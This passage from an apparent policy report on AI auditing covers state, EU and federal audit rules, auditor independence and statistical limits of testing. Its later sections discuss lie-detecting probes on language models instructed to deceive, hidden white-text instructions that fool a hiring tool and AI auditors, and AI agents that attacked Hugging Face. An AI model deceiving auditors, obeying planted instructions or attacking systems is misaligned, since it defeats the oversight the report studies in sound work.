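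Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste the time of scarce experts. But the company is the first to judge whether each one applies. The second could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are so few, particularly if they turn down work because a developer offers them little time or poor access.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. If a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

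An evaluation of this kind would be more independent than an Illinois audit, because the developer would not choose the assessor and could not lawfully refuse access. It would also be much less regular, because the Commission has to decide that a particular model warrants an evaluation, while the Illinois audit happens every year.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the IVO would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks. In the virology example, an auditor who thought the 90% threshold was too high would have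 to address that.

Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. An IVO might have to issue a supplementary report if new information cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding. IVOs would need a federal licence, mainly from CAISI. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection might encourage firms to enter the market, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

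In exchange, for three years the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Illinois's audit requirement would be among the most affected. States could still regulate how people use AI, so New York City could probably still require bias audits.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It keeps the six-monthly assessments by licensed IVOs and would have CAISI develop standards for them. The sponsors say in their summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that the bill would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards.

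| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; IVO criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 | Discussion draft | Introduced in the House |
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How often? | Every year | No set interval | Every six months | Every six months |
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | The state registers auditors and designates IVOs | CAISI, mainly | The Department of Commerce |
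| Does the auditor judge whether precautions are adequate? | No, only compliance and internal controls | Depends on the audit | Yes | Yes, whether the developer is mitigating catastrophic risks |
| Effect on state laws | Accepts equivalent federal rules instead | None | Blocks some for three years | Aims for uniform national standards |

Neither proposal has moved far. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act only as introduced.

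Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. Under the leaked text, the government could act against a model only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in writing the rules for its own examiners, and its bill is weaker on licensing than either House proposal.

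### The arguments for and against compulsory audits

Supporters argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on. Politicians in both states also say they are acting because the federal government has not. Pritzker told reporters that many in Congress and the White House were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is fair if readers keep in mind what the audit covers.

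The American public seems to support compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% favoured such standards, even if they slowed AI down. In another survey, 70% thought independent verification organisations (IVOs) were an important first step, but that survey came from Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs.

The state laws differ, but a company can deal with most of the differences by following the strictest rule. For example, Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. New York's threshold for a catastrophe is 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the other two states set it at more than 50. Fragmentation is still industry's most common complaint, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. The complaint is even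 weaker for audits, because only Illinois requires one. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if it includes audits that are at least roughly as strict. Fragmentation would become a serious problem if several states required separate audits against different criteria, and a federal law would be the best way to prevent that.

The Great American AI Act drew opposition from House Democrats, unions and consumer groups within days, much of it over the freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft is stricter on audits than the Illinois law it would suspend, but the states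 would lose more on other matters, such as incident reporting, where the federal deadline would be 15 days.

Kalkar and colleagues object that nearly all these measures focus on catastrophes. A hiring tool that runs on a frontier model could do great harm by giving thousands of nurses lower scores because of their sex, but this would not meet Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk. They argue that IVOs should also examine AI where organisations use it. Otherwise, the new profession may become very good at answering developers' questions without being much use to a hospital group deciding whether to buy a tool.

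They also fear capture, partly because evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. A licence could help if the licensing body looked for these ties and withdrew licences from firms that became too close to their clients. But licensing can also protect established firms, which are best placed to meet the entry requirements and to advise the government on writing them.

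### Auditing without an agreed standard

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for auditing the safety of frontier models. Two competent auditors could therefore read the same framework and files and disagree about whether the developer had "substantially complied".

The California Chamber of Commerce used this problem to argue against AB 1405. Laura Bennett, speaking for the chamber, called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but New York's experience with vague rules on data supports the warning.

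Delay also has a drawback, because standards for a new kind of audit tend to develop as people carry out audits and argue about the results. A sensible compromise would be to start with narrow claims that an auditor can verify, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and add judgements about adequacy as the methods improve. Illinois's act takes roughly this approach for its first audits, but has no timetable for the second step. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors practice.

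California's criteria for IVOs could eventually fill part of the gap, and Illinois auditors would be free to use them. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish them, the same day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

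## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor can take a company's money and still report honestly, but the evidence suggests that somebody else should choose the auditor, set the fee and recheck some of the work. In a field experiment on factory pollution in India, a package of such changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Few AI auditors work under similar rules. The EU requires yearly audits of large online platforms, now including ChatGPT, but lets the platforms choose their auditors. These auditors have found many breaches of routine duties but have been much more cautious about the largest risks. In the first round, only one auditor failed a client on those risks, and the social network X later replaced it.

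### What an auditor has to lose

Suppose the company that sells the CV-scoring tool pays an audit firm $50,000 a year. If the firm reports that the tool is biased, it risks losing all future fees. A favourable report carries no such risk unless somebody discovers it was wrong.

A company can get a favorable audit without bribing anyone, by sounding out several firms and hiring the one whose methods are most likely to produce a good result. Lenient auditors will then get more of the work, even if every auditor is sincere. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that an audit firm in such a market has a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Such a firm can also undercut careful rivals on price, because collecting data is a waste of money if both sides already know the conclusion.

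An audit firm has more to lose from giving an unfavourable audit if it also does consulting for the company. If it earns another $200,000 a year for helping the company with its risk documents, an unfavourable audit puts $250,000 at risk. The firm may also end up judging its own advice. Some firms in New York's market for audits of hiring tools sold both auditing and consulting.

The bias may not be deliberate. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument from psychological research that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, codes of ethics will not help much. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

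An evaluator that refuses fees may still depend on an AI company for free computing power or access to a model. METR, for example, takes donations rather than fees but depends on Anthropic for model access. Adan and colleagues treat a foundation grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, but free credits from an AI provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

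### Reputation, liability and professional rules

Auditors also have reasons to be strict. An audit firm that approves a dangerous product may lose the public's trust, be sued or lose its licence.

Concern for reputation best keeps auditors careful when the people who rely on an audit can recognise a bad one and take their business elsewhere. Investors eventually find out when a company goes bankrupt after an auditor approved its accounts, but a hospital group may never notice that its hiring tool ranks good nurses too low. The tool's seller, not the hospital group, also picks the auditor.

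People can't sue over harm they don't know about, and job applicants rarely know they have been harmed. The threat of a lawsuit can also lead auditors to say less, instead of telling the truth, to avoid giving a wrong opinion.

Even if professional rules ban the most obvious conflicts, such as owning shares in a client or charging a fee that depends on the result, an auditor can still hope that the client will hire it again.

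### Enron, PIP and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Its reputation was worth far more than either sum, and losing it destroyed the firm. Yet the risk of that loss did not cancel out the incentive to please a lucrative client, and the audit was not strict enough. In 2002, the US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

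The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and visited its factory repeatedly, but it announced the visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The case shows that an assessor who gives notice and relies on the client's paperwork can miss fraud even if it has no wish to help the client. EU law now requires notified bodies to make some unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers.

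In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software pushed the aircraft's noses down. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who responded perceived undue pressure in their certification work. A regulator that delegates its checks therefore still needs enough knowledge and staff to question the results.

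### The Gujarat experiment

These failures suggest what can go wrong, but they can't show how auditors would have behaved under different terms. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence on that question.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had several safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

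Duflo and colleagues found that these safeguards had not produced honest reports. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system with four parts:

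1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

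The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% were above it when the researchers rechecked. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just under the limit, where few of the rechecked readings fell. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

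Under the new system, this share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, and readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants where the client had not chosen them, so the change did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

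Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and they also had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

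The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could still secretly pay auditors, even if their official pay were higher. Without random assignment, auditors whose work is rechecked would still have a reason to be lenient, because they want the plant to hire them again. If the price is too low, randomly assigned auditors won't have enough money to do the work.

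Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they no longer choose who receives it.

### How much of this would work for AI

Random assignment and fixed fees would be the easiest to apply to AI audits, because neither depends on what the auditor measures. Eleven firms produced the published audits of hiring tools in New York, which would be enough for a city agency to assign them to companies at random.

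Rechecks would work for narrow tests. A second laboratory could give the hiring tool the same 2,000 pairs of CVs and compare its results with the auditor's. But it would need the exact version the auditor tested. In Gujarat, the median recheck came ten days after the audit, and a software company might update its tool in that time.

The bonus for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. A pollution reading has a true value, and two engineers with the same equipment should get roughly the same figure. No comparable measurement shows whether a frontier developer's precautions are adequate. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second auditor, they would have a reason to give conventional opinions, and one who noticed a new danger could lose money by reporting it.

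Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the overseer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could hide a known bias in a copy of the hiring tool and see which auditors found it. The regulator would catch auditors who don't run their tests, but would learn little about their ability to find faults nobody has thought of.

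Gujarat also had two advantages that frontier AI lacks. It had dozens of audit firms, and assigning auditors by lottery would change little with only two or three to choose from. Its regulator could also shut down a plant, whereas an unfavorable audit in Illinois will not by itself stop a developer from selling its model.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a large, current example of a system in which companies buy their own audits. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, including in how it recommends content and how it assesses systemic risks such as the spread of illegal material and harm to children. In August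 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered, as a very large search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The platform chooses its auditor and pays it directly, though the act sets some rules to protect the auditor's independence. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. The European Commission explains that the platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it and respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations.

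Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG has published two comparisons of the results, *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The firm has an interest in making the audits look useful, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

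| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

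The percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Failing a single duty can be enough for a negative overall opinion, so the results for individual duties are more informative.

These auditors do not approve everything. In the second round, 43% of the reports were negative about compliance with the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check this by sampling cases and reading the dates, which takes little judgement, and a platform would find it hard to dispute the result.

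#### Cautious opinions on the biggest risks

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks require much more judgement. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports. Most opinions on these duties were positive, some with comments. Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented its risks and linked each one to a remedy. For example, platforms must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one.

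The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating the companies. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. KPMG writes that the investigations prevented auditors from getting all the documents they needed. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

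The group's argument has some merit, but an auditor could still give its conclusions from the evidence it did see. The group's approach also leaves out the auditor's judgement on matters where regulators already suspect a problem. Audit firms have also applied it inconsistently. In the second round, auditors gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, but gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason.

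#### How X changed its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the group's guidance. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the systemic risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data risks, but could not produce it.

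X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it after a time. X's motive is not on record, but the episode shows that a platform can replace a critical auditor with one whose published position makes a critical opinion unlikely. A harsh report does not always lead a platform to change auditors, though. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children two years running. Pornhub again refused to verify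 the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites, and FTI rejected the argument.

#### Are the results improving?

KPMG describes the rise in positive opinions between the two rounds as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed problems that the first audits found, but the second round also included four new services, and the auditors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of them of any service. This may be partly because KPMG, when counting, applied the auditor's opinion on a whole article of the act to every duty within it.

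Auditors also reasonably complain about the criteria. KPMG found that many platforms had written benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to test, and it sees a need for more guidance on systemic risks. An auditor appointed by someone other than the platform would face the same difficulty. The risk assessments themselves have drawn harsher criticism. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), a civil-society review, identifies five major gaps in them and expresses doubt that they provide meaningful accountability.

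By 1 December 2026, only some of the third-round reports had appeared, so there was no full count of opinions. Comparisons with earlier years will be harder because the audits now also cover a code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Generative AI has become a larger part of the risk assessments. For example, X acknowledges that AI features make it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but mostly describes this as a risk from content made elsewhere. Because the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images, an auditor that follows the European Contact Group's guidance may give no opinion on the matter.

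### Ways to loosen the tie

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditor's income no longer depends on one client | Somebody must set and collect the fees |
| Assignment by a regulator | The auditee can't shop for a lenient auditor | Needs many competent firms and an impartial regulator |
| Rotation | No relationship lasts too long | The next auditor also wants the client to like it |
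| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't move straight to a job with the auditee | Shuts out people with recent experience |
| An overseer of auditors | Careless auditors can lose their licence | Needs agreed standards, and the client may still choose |
| Public auditors | There is no client to lose | Taxpayers pay, and politicians may interfere |

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates without burdening taxpayers. A fund that collects money from companies and distributes it to evaluators could do this. If contributions are voluntary, the largest contributors can threaten to leave, so a compulsory levy would be safer. A fixed fee also gives auditors a reason to finish early, because they earn the same for three days' work as for thirty. Gujarat dealt with this problem by rechecking auditors' work.

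Assigning auditors is the most direct way to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones, but it gives power to whoever makes the assignments. A government could send a sympathetic auditor to one company and a hostile one to another. Choosing auditors by lottery, as Gujarat did, is a simple defence where there are plenty of audit firms. Frontier developers would also need a way to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest or poor security, but the number of objections would need to be limited.

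Compulsory rotation of auditors looks weak on its own. Gujarat's auditors filed false readings even though they had to leave each plant after three years. If the company still chooses the replacement, each change gives it another chance to look for a lenient auditor. New auditors also need time to learn a complicated system. After Enron, three former heads of the US financial markets regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

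Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. The one-year ban that California dropped from its bill covered only auditors who left to join a company they had audited. The wider rule they recommend would also stop a former employee from examining her own work. But much of the knowledge auditors need is inside the companies, so a long ban would keep out some of the most capable people.

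Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since Enron. It would be a non-profit organisation with the power to withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also carry out Gujarat-style rechecks. But it would see the work only after the client had chosen the auditor, and it couldn't easily discipline a firm for poor judgement until there were standards defining good judgement.

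Public auditors don't have to please clients, but they may face pressure from ministers who want the industry to grow. They also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Government institutes that test frontier models still need the developers' consent, so public funding alone would not make auditors fully independent.

Standard contracts would cost less than any of these. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and common terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for auditors who accept tighter limits. Auditors would still have a reason to please the company, because they would want it to hire them again.

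Combining random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and occasional rechecks would probably work best for hiring tools and similar products, because the tests are repeatable and several firms can do them. For frontier developers, an overseer and fixed-term contracts that the developer can't end early seem more realistic for now, though auditors would still have some reason to please the developer.

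### Too few auditors to choose from

Rules that exclude auditors with conflicts of interest reduce the number available. Suppose five firms are competent to examine a frontier developer, but two have recently advised it and a third has reached the limit on how long it may audit the same company. If one of the remaining two has just hired the developer's former head of safety, only one firm is eligible, and neither the developer nor the regulator can choose another.

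Kalkar and colleagues say that the evaluator workforce is young and that the bodies that would set its standards have barely formed. They also report that developers have demanded very short turnaround times, which small organisations find hardest to meet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists form consortia or work as subcontractors, so that no firm needs expertise in every subject. That would increase the supply of auditors, though a small subcontractor might depend on the lead auditor for its next job.

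The shortage is worse outside a few rich countries. Adan and colleagues write that the computing power, data and model access needed for evaluation belong largely to developers or to institutions in a few well-resourced countries. They cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Kenya's limited part in the 2025 joint exercise fits this pattern. In all three exercises that the international network of government AI institutes has published, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. A regulator in Nairobi that wanted an independent audit of a hiring tool in Kiswahili might therefore find people who know the language but need someone else's equipment to run the tests.

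AI agents could increase the supply of auditors, but adding agents does not necessarily add independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a formula from survey statistics to auditors who tend to miss the same faults. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, *n* auditors are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and adding more never raises that figure above two. The correlation is likely to be highest when the agents run on the same model, and an auditor who rents that model from the company under audit also depends on the company for access to it.

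## How much can an audit find out?

An honest auditor can measure how a system behaves in common situations, but may miss rare failures, faults that the auditor's tools share, and anything that a developer hides. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, for example, an auditor needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. Seeing a model's internal workings helps with some questions but hardly at all with others. Audits that could rule out deliberate deception by a frontier developer aren't yet feasible.

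### Access to the model

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, where an auditor can only send questions and read answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, repeats the argument. An auditor with black-box access has to find by trial and error the wording that makes a model misbehave, while one who can see the model's internal state can search more effectively. The main danger is a false negative, where the audit misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

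In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much difference access makes. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much access a probe had to the inside of the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

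The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. This is similar to the impact ratio in New York's audits. The researchers built 1,650 small models with known gaps. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. Someone auditing the hiring tool for sex bias would probably gain more from testing a few thousand extra CVs than from looking inside the model.

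In the second task, the auditor had to detect a cheating developer. For example, when the auditor submits a woman's CV, the provider might secretly run a similar man's CV and return that result instead. Probes based only on the final yes-or-no answer scored 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries (a perfect score is 1). Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. A developer can easily swap one answer, but would find it much harder to fake all the internal calculations that lead to it. Even so, full access raised the average only to about 0.7.

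The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. The researchers used transcripts from four models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In some transcripts, the model had been instructed to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers (0.90). With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

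However, the lie detectors worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something. On one kind of lie, two of the models' detectors did no better than guessing, and more access to the model made the results worse. The probes had probably learned details of the training examples rather than general signs of lying. Real auditors rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the deception they are looking for, so the lower figure is a better guide to what they could do.

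The exact numbers from the first two tasks shouldn't be applied to commercial systems, because the audited models were tiny and had only five inputs. A better auditing method might also find out more with the same access. But the experiments are good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is checking. A law that gave auditors full access but too few queries would help little with bias. If it instead allowed unlimited queries but no access to the model's internals, a dishonest developer could still deceive them.

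#### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model, information about it and the time allowed as separate things. An auditor with full access to a model for four days may find less than one with good black-box access for a month. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues report that the three could not query the main model involved.

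The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- **AL1**: black-box access and minimal information. This may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2**: "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of the model's internals, and substantial information, for example about its safeguards and the developer's own test results. This would suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
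- **AL3**: white-box access, meaning a full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information. This would suit a step change in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

More access also creates risks. An evaluator who sees the probability a model assigns to each word can work out details of the model's design, and one who can switch off its safeguards could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with monitored connections, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do.

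Documents alone may not be enough for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Scientific American that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, because auditors mainly need people to talk to (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

### What a clean set of tests proves

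A system that passes all 100 of an auditor's tests could still fail about 3% of the time. If it fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make passing every test less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

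If an AI system passes 100 tests out of 100, an auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests with no failures. If the system fails one of the 3,000, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 1.6 in 1,000.

These limits matter when many people use a system. The hiring tool might sometimes give a CV a score of zero because it can't read the layout. An auditor who tries 300 CVs without a problem can conclude only that this happens to fewer than about 1% of applicants. If the hospital group receives 50,000 applications a year, up to about 500 people could still lose their chance of a job because of this fault.

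The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand CVs in the same template are closer to one test than to 3,000. The limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose inputs that make a system fail instead of drawing them at random. Auditors therefore also search deliberately for failures, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur in ordinary use.

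For the worst harms, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A person who judged one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, so auditors increasingly use AI models to judge the answers.

### When the checker shares the fault

An AI model can read three million answers, but it may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote them. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the formula for two checkers, A and B, that miss a fault with probabilities *p*ᴀ and *p*ʙ. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

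P(both miss) = *p*ᴀ*p*ʙ + *ρ*√(*p*ᴀ(1 − *p*ᴀ)*p*ʙ(1 − *p*ʙ))

Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% do (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). Out of 10,000 faults, that is 550 instead of 100. With a correlation of 1, the second checker would add nothing, and 1,000 would get through.

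A shared model raises the correlation, and shared training data or safety filters can too. If an applicant's hidden instructions in white text fool the hiring tool, they may well fool an auditing agent built on the same model. Using another company's model helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as only two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text rather than auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide.

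Researchers had already seen this problem in conventional software. In a well-known experiment, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

The best remedy is a different kind of check, such as an ordinary program that compares the hiring tool's scores for each pair of CVs without using AI, or a person who repeats the most important tests. But an ordinary program finds only the problems its author designed it to detect, so it can't replace a model that reads for unexpected ones.

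Developers already rely heavily on AI to check their models. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says that most of Anthropic's safety report on that model is "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". This is one critic's description, but if it is even roughly right, an outside auditor who also uses Claude would be less independent than readers might assume.

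### Models that recognise a test

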